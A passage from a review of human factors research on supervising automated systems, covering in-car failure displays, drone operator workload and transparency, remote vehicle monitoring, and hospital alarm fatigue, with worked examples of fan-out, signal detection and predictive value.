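In a silent failure, the system carries on without an alert, so there is no obvious moment for an explanation. The last scene in Matsuo's experiment was a mild case, since the automation at least switched off. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may keep driving. The driver then has to rely on what they already know about the car, what they can see through the windscreen, and any information the car displays all the time.

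Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of this last kind. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 car, which requires the driver to watch the road. The researchers overlaid images on the view ahead and assigned 12 drivers to each display:

| Display | When the car is working | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Detected objects | Coloured boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and signs | The hazard has no box |
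| Planned path | A green line showing the next 3 to 5 seconds | The line runs through the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | A missing box, a line through the hazard, or both |

Half of the drivers drove by day and half at night. Each driver encountered six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved hidden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

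The displays had different effects on awareness and trust. Drivers who saw only the detected objects rated their own awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, who averaged 5.2 out of 7. Their ratings were also higher than those of drivers who saw both the objects and the planned path, which suggests that the combined display may have been too cluttered. Trust rose from an average of 45.7 by 15.5 points with the path alone and by 20.8 with both.

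It is doubtful that more trust helps when a car has just driven towards a pedestrian. In *Under pressure*, a simulator study of ransomware and screen failures, drivers who did not resume control after a failure had higher trust scores than those who did, whether the failure was silent or announced. Trust may have led them to do nothing, or they may have trusted the car more because they had done nothing and come to no harm.

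Wang and colleagues found no significant direct effect of any display on whether drivers took over in time, but they did find an indirect effect. They used mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through another variable from the part that doesn't. In their model, each display raised awareness, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over. The table gives the sum of the direct and indirect effects on the model's scale, where zero means no effect.

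| Display, compared with none | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

For the planned path, the two parts cancel out, so the model does not predict more takeovers from drivers who see it. The sum is more promising for the detected objects, but the estimates are very imprecise. The direct effect of that display could plausibly be between −0.68 and 0.70, so the display could have a large benefit or do net harm.

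It is also uncertain whether the displays affected takeovers through drivers' awareness. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had turned out. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian would probably report more awareness than one who had hit a pedestrian, so success may have raised the ratings rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. They could randomly assign displays but not awareness, so other differences between drivers, such as skill, could also have affected both awareness and success.

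The sample was too small to settle the matter. The researchers calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays. The paper also contradicts itself about driving at night. Its statistics show lower awareness at night, but the discussion section describes higher awareness and attributes it to drivers being more vigilant in the dark.

The standard for a successful takeover was also easy to meet. Drivers only had to turn the wheel by more than ten degrees or press the brake more than a tenth of the way in the roughly ten seconds before the collision, and the simulator paused as soon as they did. On average, they had only 1.1 seconds left before the collision, while an evasive manoeuvre seems to need four, so many of these successful takeovers might have ended in a crash. The analysis also covers only real failures, so it can't show whether the displays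 led to more needless interventions.

Visibility affected takeover timing more clearly than the car's display did. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

However, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures. This makes sense, because a green line running through a pedestrian is visibly wrong, while a missing box is easy to overlook. But drivers have to be watching the road to notice either, so such displays suit Level 2 cars better than Level 3 cars, whose drivers may be looking at a tablet.

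### Showing how uncertain the car is

A car can also display how uncertain it is, which may prompt drivers to look up before any takeover request. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) describes two early versions from 2013. Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face in unclear situations, and these drivers had more time left before a collision. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Compared with drivers without the bars, drivers with them spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, yet took over faster. They may have used the bars to judge when it was safe to look away.

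Kunze and colleagues gave the idea a harder test, with a single takeover at the end of a 20-minute drive. They reasoned that repeated failures would be unrealistic and that people are worse at detecting rare failures. Their 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove through fog of varying density. Half of the conditions included an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 beats a minute when drivers could see for a kilometre to 140 when they could see for only 91 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. The takeover request came seven seconds before a collision.

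Drivers who had the heartbeat display looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, had better situation awareness before the critical moment and took over more safely. But their workload was higher, and the display interfered with their task on the tablet. This is a serious drawback at Level 3, where the main attraction is that drivers can do something else.

The display's position is also a problem. Kunze (2017) pointed out in *Enhancing driving safety* that drivers must glance at the instrument panel regularly to notice a change in uncertainty, so they may miss one. The red flash partly solved this, but a driver absorbed in a tablet could miss that too. A sound or vibration would be harder to miss, but drivers might start to ignore it if it came with every patch of fog.

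These displays also depend on the car having some sign that it might fail. Fog is an easy case because the car can measure visibility and the driver can judge it by looking up. But in the silent failures in Wang's experiment, nothing in the car's data marked the hazard as a problem. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian on a clear day, a heartbeat tied to visibility will stay at 50 beats a minute.

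## What do operators of drones and remote vehicles need to see?

A driver supervises one car, but a drone operator may supervise several vehicles at once. Even when all of them are flying themselves well, the operator has only seconds to check each one before moving on to the next. In that time the operator has to work out what the vehicle is doing, whether its plan is sound and whether to change it.

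### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate called fan-out, which uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of four other drones and return to the first just as it needs attention again. The fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or five drones.

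This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help and immediately understands the situation. In practice, drones lose time waiting. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, distinguish three kinds of wait. A drone may wait while the operator deals with it, in a queue while the operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator has lost track of events and doesn't realise that it needs attention.

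A simple way to allow for the extra waiting is to add it to the interaction time. If the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the drone and understand its situation again, and the drone spends 5 seconds in the queue, the estimate falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1, or three drones.

Situation awareness also tends to fall as workload rises. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of about 20% among people inspecting a site with uncrewed vehicles. An extra drone may therefore make the operator slower with all the others.

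The formula can also be turned round to give the longest time an operator can spend on each visit, which is the neglect time divided by the number of other drones. With a neglect time of 60 seconds and 10 seconds to rebuild awareness, the results are:

| Drones | Seconds per visit | Seconds left after rebuilding awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 9 | 7.5 | None |

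Reading an explanation adds time to every visit to a vehicle, but it can save more time than it takes by helping the operator rebuild their understanding of the situation faster. If a message takes three seconds to read and cuts the rebuilding from ten seconds to four, the operator saves three seconds per visit. The operator loses those three seconds of reading time if the message only repeats what the map already shows.

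### Predictions that made things worse

Mitchell and colleagues tested four levels of decision support on people who each managed four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves, and the operator had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time while the plans kept changing.

One level, which the researchers call collaborative, predicted when the operator might become overloaded and suggested ways to relieve the pressure. It produced the worst performance of the four levels. The researchers blame the graphic that displayed the predictions. They say operators used it to try to perfect the schedule for all four drones when they should have been fixing the next few minutes, and that the extra work overwhelmed them.

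The highest level of automation was management by exception, in which the computer goes ahead unless the operator objects. It had the best overall score and did best on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target, which the overall score did not show.

Most of the waiting in the experiment came from lost awareness. Mitchell and colleagues think this kind of waiting is hard to eliminate and will firmly limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. Drones have become far more capable since 2005, which lengthens neglect time. But an operator who has ignored a drone for ten minutes probably has more to catch up on than one who looked at it a minute ago, so fan-out may not grow in proportion to neglect time.

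### The plan, the reasons and the outcome

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows a system's state, reasoning and expected outcomes. Much of the research on drones uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples here are invented:

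| Level | What the interface shows | Example for a drone carrying medical supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Taking the valley route to the clinic" |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "The ridge route is shorter but too windy" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Arrival in nine minutes, 80% chance of enough power to return" |

An operator can use a prediction without knowing the reasoning behind it, so transparency doesn't have to build level by level, as awareness does in Endsley's theory. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough.

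This is plausible, because an operator can compare an outcome with the goal almost at a glance, while checking a chain of reasoning takes longer. But an operator who sees only "valley route, nine minutes" can't discover that the drone has the wind wrong. In that respect, a message without reasons is close to a command display. Chen and colleagues suggest the idea but don't test it. The main experiments described below can't settle it either, because they add the reasons and the outcomes together.

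Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always raise trust, because seeing how an unreliable system works should make people trust it less. They want operators to accept good plans and reject bad ones. They also note that an operator can rightly reject a bad plan and then replace it with another bad one, an outcome missing from the usual table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

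### Which vehicle to send

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a long series of experiments on transparency with one simulated task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in detail. A participant must choose which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The importance of each score changes from mission to mission, as do conditions such as rain, which alter a vehicle's scores if they lie on its route.

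A decision aid called the Recommender recommends one of two vehicles, and the participant accepts that advice or picks the other. The aid is right on 75% or 80% of missions, depending on the experiment. When it is wrong, it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

Suppose that travel time matters most, and that vehicle 1 scores 20 and vehicle 2 scores 24, where lower scores are better. Rain on vehicle 1's route raises its score by 6 to 26, which makes vehicle 2 the better choice. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it recommends vehicle 1.

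With low transparency, participants see the recommendation and the weight the aid gives each score. They have to spot the rain on the map and do the sum themselves. With high transparency, they also see bar graphs of the aid's own scores, with a symbol above each bar for every condition the aid took into account. The rain symbol would be missing above vehicle 1's bar, so a participant could catch the error by comparing the graph with the map. But someone who looked only at the graph would see a shorter bar with a green border, which would make the wrong choice look well supported.

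On a tenth of the missions where the aid's advice was correct, the researchers also had it make a mistake too small to change the answer, so that rejecting its advice at the first sign of an error wouldn't always work.

### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft tested transparency under time pressure most directly, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. With 12 seconds, they used advice from an automated aid less accurately and felt a heavier workload. High transparency made them more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it more usable, but transparency did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit.

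As an invented example, suppose people with 25 seconds are right on 80% of missions with low transparency and 85% with high, while people with 12 seconds are right on 70% and 75%. The graphs raise accuracy by five points at either time limit, and the shorter limit lowers it by ten points with or without the graphs. A designer who cut the time and added the graphs would therefore lower accuracy from 80% to 75%. If transparency protected people from time pressure, the gap between the 25-second and 12-second groups would be smaller with the graphs.

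The gains also came mostly from missions in which the aid's advice was correct. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment with the same task, reports that Tatasciore and Loft's participants improved more at accepting correct advice than at rejecting wrong advice, and became more willing to agree with the aid in general.

One possible reason is that checking the graphs against the map takes time and concentration. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which transparency made people more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention. The experiment didn't vary the time allowed, but being hurried may affect people in much the same way as struggling to concentrate. In an earlier experiment by the same group, transparency also did not offset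 the harm from giving people a second task.

Even 12 seconds is much longer than the roughly three seconds a driver has to choose a manoeuvre. Three bar graphs would be useless to that driver, and the experiment does not show how well a much simpler display would work.

### How detail can make people agree too much

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's six experiments comparing high and low transparency. High transparency led people to accept more of the correct advice and make correct decisions faster, with a lower workload and higher sensitivity (d'). But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing.

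It may seem odd that people can get better at telling good advice from bad without catching more of the bad. The formula for d' shows how. A negative c here means a lean towards agreeing. In one of the pooled experiments, people accepted correct advice on 88% of missions with low transparency and 92% with high. Suppose that they also accepted 30% of the wrong advice with either display:

| Transparency | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
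|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
| High | 92% | 30% | 1.93 | −0.44 |

If the aid is right on 80 missions out of 100, high transparency leads to about three more correct decisions, all on missions where the aid was right. The operator still approves six wrong plans. This improves the total, but it doesn't help if the operator is there to stop the aid's mistakes.

The results of that experiment were less favourable than the example. The bias towards agreeing grew stronger, from −0.30 to −0.48, and sensitivity did not change significantly. People rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with high transparency, though that difference could easily be chance.

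Other experiments found clearer harm. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that people given high transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse overall at telling it from correct advice. Loft and colleagues, in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), found that transparency led people to check the aid's advice less and decide faster. They count this as a benefit because it saves effort, but it is a benefit only if the advice is reliable, since an operator who has stopped checking will also approve bad plans faster.

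The evidence is mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones.

People's expectations of the aid may explain part of the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. They may have looked at the graphs less closely when they expected the aid to be right. If so, transparency is least helpful for catching a reliable system's rare errors, because operators are least likely to be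 looking for them.

The kind of detail matters too. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles with the help of a software agent that suggested new routes. In the first experiment, they could see information about their current route but not about the suggested one. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. When further information made the situation ambiguous, they became complacent again and performed worse.

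In the second experiment, people could see information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect. This suggests that reasons help most when operators have little other information for judging a plan. A person who doesn't know how to interpret an extra detail may find it easier to defer to the machine than to resolve the doubt.

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't seem to solve the problem, even though it would prevent people from deferring to it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the extra information with and without a recommendation in the vehicle task. People seemed to scrutinise the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when they had one. They were also faster and more accurate with a recommendation. In the icing experiment, by contrast, wrong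 commands did more harm than wrong status information. Gegoff's participants had to weigh several numbers quickly, which may have made them more dependent on a suggested answer.

### Does it help to say how sure the machine is?

A confidence score seems well suited to a hurried operator because it takes a second to read and indicates which advice needs checking. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested one on 131 students, who had up to 25 seconds for each of 200 missions. About half of them saw a label with each recommendation, where "highly confident" meant 90% confidence and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and each appeared on about half the missions.

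Overall, the students with labels were no more accurate or faster than those without, and they trusted the aid about as much. But they did use the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, so they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Their bias shifted from one mission to the next, while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

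When advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting it more often doesn't by itself improve accuracy. With only two vehicles to choose from, someone who always rejects the advice is right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who always accepts it. The label can improve accuracy only if it leads people to check the advice better. The students spent more time on the missions with this advice, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad, and the detailed graphs didn't change this.

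A confidence score looked more useful in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment with pilots, which followed up the work on icing. Pilots who saw a continuously updated measure of the aid's confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it without checking. Some said they did this, which meant they also rejected the advice when it was right.

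If low confidence means "probably wrong", a confidence score can therefore save a hurried person from checking. If it means "probably right, but less so than usual", the person still has to find the error. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that scores might help more when people have a second task and less time to check. Nobody in that experiment had only 12 seconds, so it can't show whether people under that much time pressure would benefit.

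### Letting operators choose how much to see

Operators could call up detail when they want it, if it helps on some missions and gets in the way on others. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read information more carefully if they had asked for it, and tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. The students could open the detailed graphs instantly with one click.

The students asked for them on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second, nearly a quarter of the students never asked, and about one in seven asked every time. Having the choice made the students no more accurate than having either fixed display, and in the first experiment it raised their workload.

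Participants wanted more detail on missions they had rated as harder, at 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. But they were not significantly more likely to want it when a wrong decision would cost them more of their bonus. An operator who thinks a dangerous decision is easy may therefore never open the explanation that would reveal the mistake.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system detected when participants trusted the aid too much or too little, and prompted them to take their time and check the display. These prompts didn't improve accuracy either, although the more transparent display again did.

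Practice seems to matter more. In the second experiment on operator choice, students who saw the detailed graphs were no better at judging the advice in the first set of 50 missions than students who saw the simple display, but they were clearly better by the third set. This is encouraging for professional operators, who use the same display every day, but less so for someone who has to make sense of an unfamiliar explanation in an emergency.

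All of these experiments used students and gave them two options, so nobody could reject a bad plan and choose another bad one. The experiments also asked participants for every decision, but an operator watching several vehicles often has to notice, without being prompted, that a decision is needed.

### When the vehicle stops and gives no warning

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched simulated video feeds from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles driving around Coventry. The vehicles often stopped, for instance at traffic lights or to let out a passenger, and usually moved off again after about 20 seconds. When a vehicle sent a request for help or appeared to be stuck, the person watching was supposed to assign it to a remote driver. This happened about once every ten minutes for each vehicle, so someone watching nine vehicles faced such a case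 about every 67 seconds.

Each feed had a timer, a coloured border and a short text message giving the reason for a stop. The border normally turned from green to amber after the vehicle had been stopped for ten seconds. At the end of each session, the researchers kept it green for one long stop. People intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more of the vehicles that needed help.

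Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a general urge to act, which the amber border reduced by suggesting that the vehicle was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that the instructions described amber as a stop that was probably temporary, so people had good reason to find it reassuring. Green meant that the vehicle was moving, so a green border around one that had plainly been standing still for half a minute looked like a fault, and calling for help was reasonable. Either way, the missing alert seems to have changed people's readiness to intervene rather than their ability to pick out the vehicles that needed it.

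The text messages had the strongest influence. When a vehicle requested help, people provided it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94% of the time. Relying on the messages is efficient as long as the vehicle can detect when it needs help. The figures don't show how often people would have noticed a stuck vehicle that had failed to detect the problem.

People also became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The message explained why the vehicle had stopped but didn't show any progress, and one participant described becoming increasingly convinced that something had broken. Several participants asked for updates or a camera inside the vehicle.

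Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when all is well and no message when its confidence is low. This seems risky with nine vehicles on the screen, because a missing message may be as easy to overlook as a missing box around a hazard.

### When two machines disagree

A second vehicle can provide the independent check that a single machine's explanation lacks. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a self-driving ground vehicle on a supply run while a drone scouted the route ahead. In half the cases, the drone's view conflicted with what the ground vehicle's sensors detected.

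People were more likely to take control when the drone and the vehicle conflicted, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. With so few participants, a modest delay could have gone undetected. People still valued the drone's view despite the frequent conflicts, saying it gave them an overview and made them feel safer. More takeovers are an improvement only if they were necessary, and a conflict alone doesn't show which machine is wrong.

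Sometimes the drone and the vehicle show different things and neither is wrong. If the drone is 500 metres ahead of a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, the vehicle reaches the place in the drone's picture 90 seconds later, and by then a truck may have moved onto the road or off it. Andersson and Othman therefore recommend showing the time difference between the two views and letting operators replay what the drone saw. A label such as "seen 90 seconds ago" is short enough for a hurried operator to read, and it may explain the conflict without describing either machine's reasoning. They propose this design in their thesis but did not test whether it leads to better decisions.

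### Novices step in sooner

Operators also differ in how long they are willing to wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or failed to go on into unexplored territory. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to head for. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened.

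The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and the five with substantial experience. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling or getting close to a wall. The others waited until the robot was closer to failing, apparently because they knew it could sometimes free itself.

The difference may be less certain than it looks. The statistics treat the 108 runs as if they came from 108 people, but each person contributed four, and only five participants were experienced. The robot also failed in every tunnel, so stepping in was always right eventually. An early intervention might have cut short a recovery or saved time, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

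If novices do intervene too soon, they may need a different message than experts do. An expert who sees the robot roll back down a slope may already know that it will try again, but a novice might need the words "second attempt, trying a different angle" to know that waiting is reasonable. No one in the experiment received such a message, so we can only guess that it would make novices more patient. It could also make them wait too long for a robot that can't climb the slope.

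## Why do people stop responding to alarms?

Researchers have studied ignored alarms most closely in hospitals, where monitors track patients' heartbeat, breathing and blood oxygen and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. Staff who have heard many alarms that needed no action tend to respond to later ones more slowly, or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. It matters for explanations because a supervisor who ignores an alert won't read the explanation that comes with it.

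Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear one about every four minutes.

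Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even toothbrushing could look like a lethal rhythm on the monitor. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, because six of the monitor's seven views of the heart had a weak signal and the monitor missed heartbeats. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

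Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, but guidelines call for drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms for this rhythm were true, and 12 of those episodes lasted that long, all of them life-threatening. The monitors gave about 3,500 alarms for the rhythm, so a nurse would have had to answer roughly 300 to find each one that met the guideline.

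### Slower responses after needless alarms

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long it took the nurse to go in or look through a window or door. Nurses took longer when the same child had set off many needless alarms in the previous two hours. These are the response times from the researchers' statistical model:

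| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could a heavier workload, which the sample was too small to adjust for. The nurses may also have been making a reasonable guess, since someone who has responded to 30 alarms and found a baby kicking each time has good reason to expect the same again. Ward nurses may have been slower partly because only 1.0% of the alarms on the ward needed action, compared with 12.9% in intensive care, but they also had more patients.

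Alarms that needed action were so rare that the study can't show whether nurses were slow to respond to those. A later video study, described by Becker's Hospital Review, had the same limitation, since just 50 of the 11,745 alarms recorded over 551 hours of care needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Some alarms get no response. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), trained observers in two Israeli intensive care units recorded whether anyone reacted to each monitor alarm. Staff reacted to 65% of alarms in the children's unit and 50% in the adult unit. The researchers counted a glance towards the monitor as a reaction and excluded irrelevant alarms.

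### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous events and wrongly flags 5% of safe cases, and that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, which makes 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, known as the positive predictive value, is

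95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

or about 1 in 54. The detector makes few mistakes per case, but there are so many safe cases that its mistakes on them swamp the real alarms. As Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out, this can happen even with very sensitive detectors.

An engineer can raise the threshold so that the alarm sounds only on stronger evidence. If the evidence follows the bell-shaped curves of signal detection theory, the results for 100,000 cases are:

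| Safe cases flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Dangerous events missed | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 5 | 54 |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 42 | 2.7 |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

To make half of the alarms real, the engineer has to let the detector miss half of the dangerous events. A better detector would avoid this, but to catch 95% of dangerous events with half of its alarms real, it would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of safe cases, down from 5%.

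Designers usually accept false alarms because a missed event can kill someone, while a needless check only takes time. If 1 alarm in 54 is real, responding is worthwhile when a missed event is more than 53 times as bad as a needless check. By that standard, a nurse should respond to every alarm that might mean a stopped heart. But 187 one-minute checks would take more than three hours of a 12-hour shift, and the nurse has other work to do. The same arithmetic applies to a car that requests takeovers for hazards that are rarely real, or a software agent that keeps asking for permission.

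### Matching, mistrust and overload

People tend to respond less often to alarms that are less often right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

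Matching is a poor strategy if ignoring a real alarm and answering a false one are equally bad. When 75% of alarms are real, someone who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who matches also ignores a quarter of the real alarms, or three-quarters of them when only 25% of alarms are real. With the detector that is right once in 54 alarms, someone who matched perfectly would answer about 2% of alarms, and so about 2% of the real ones.

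Responses may also drop more suddenly than matching implies. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that Getty's participants mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were real, but were clearly slower when 25% were. In hospitals, the share of alarms that are real is often well below 25%.

Mistrust can do more harm than matching, because a person who has stopped trusting an alarm may dismiss it without thinking about what it could mean. A person who matches has still judged the alarm's reliability about right. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one intensive care nurse described silencing an alarm without checking when it kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another recalled that a patient's blood pressure suddenly fell while a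 colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but did not recover well.

Overload can stop people from responding even to alarms they believe. When a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators faced hundreds of alarms in a very short time, and none of their instruments showed that the valve was open. According to Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, the operators settled on several wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit. They needed fewer alarms, and one that pointed to the valve, because more accurate alarms would not have solved the problem.

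### What false alarms do to the silence between them

An alarm system also provides information when it is quiet. Joachim Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. For example, if a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner can ignore some of the alarms and still sleep without worrying when it is quiet.

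Dixon and Wickens tested this with pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots steered it along a route and searched for targets while an aid monitored four gauges for faults and sounded an alert when it detected one. More missed faults reduced only reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts, but more false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking. Frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

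The drone experiments had little statistical power, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive test on 32 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid for detecting failures, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

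Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings (a d' of 2.04) than students whose aid missed failures (2.61) or who had no aid (3.03). Students given false alarms went along with 35% of them, while students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of those failures themselves.

When no alert had sounded, students whose aid gave false alarms also followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect aid. This suggests that they were still checking the gauge, even though their aid never missed a failure. The false alarms seem to have made them trust the aid less when it was silent, too. But each group had only about eight students, and Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments in which compliance and reliance did stay separate.

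### How unreliable can an aid be before it does harm?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which people do better without an aid. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. The displays in the icing experiment were also right 70% of the time.

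Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used stricter rules for choosing studies and measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance. They estimated the crossing point at 65%, but with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made people worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data would show no crossing point.

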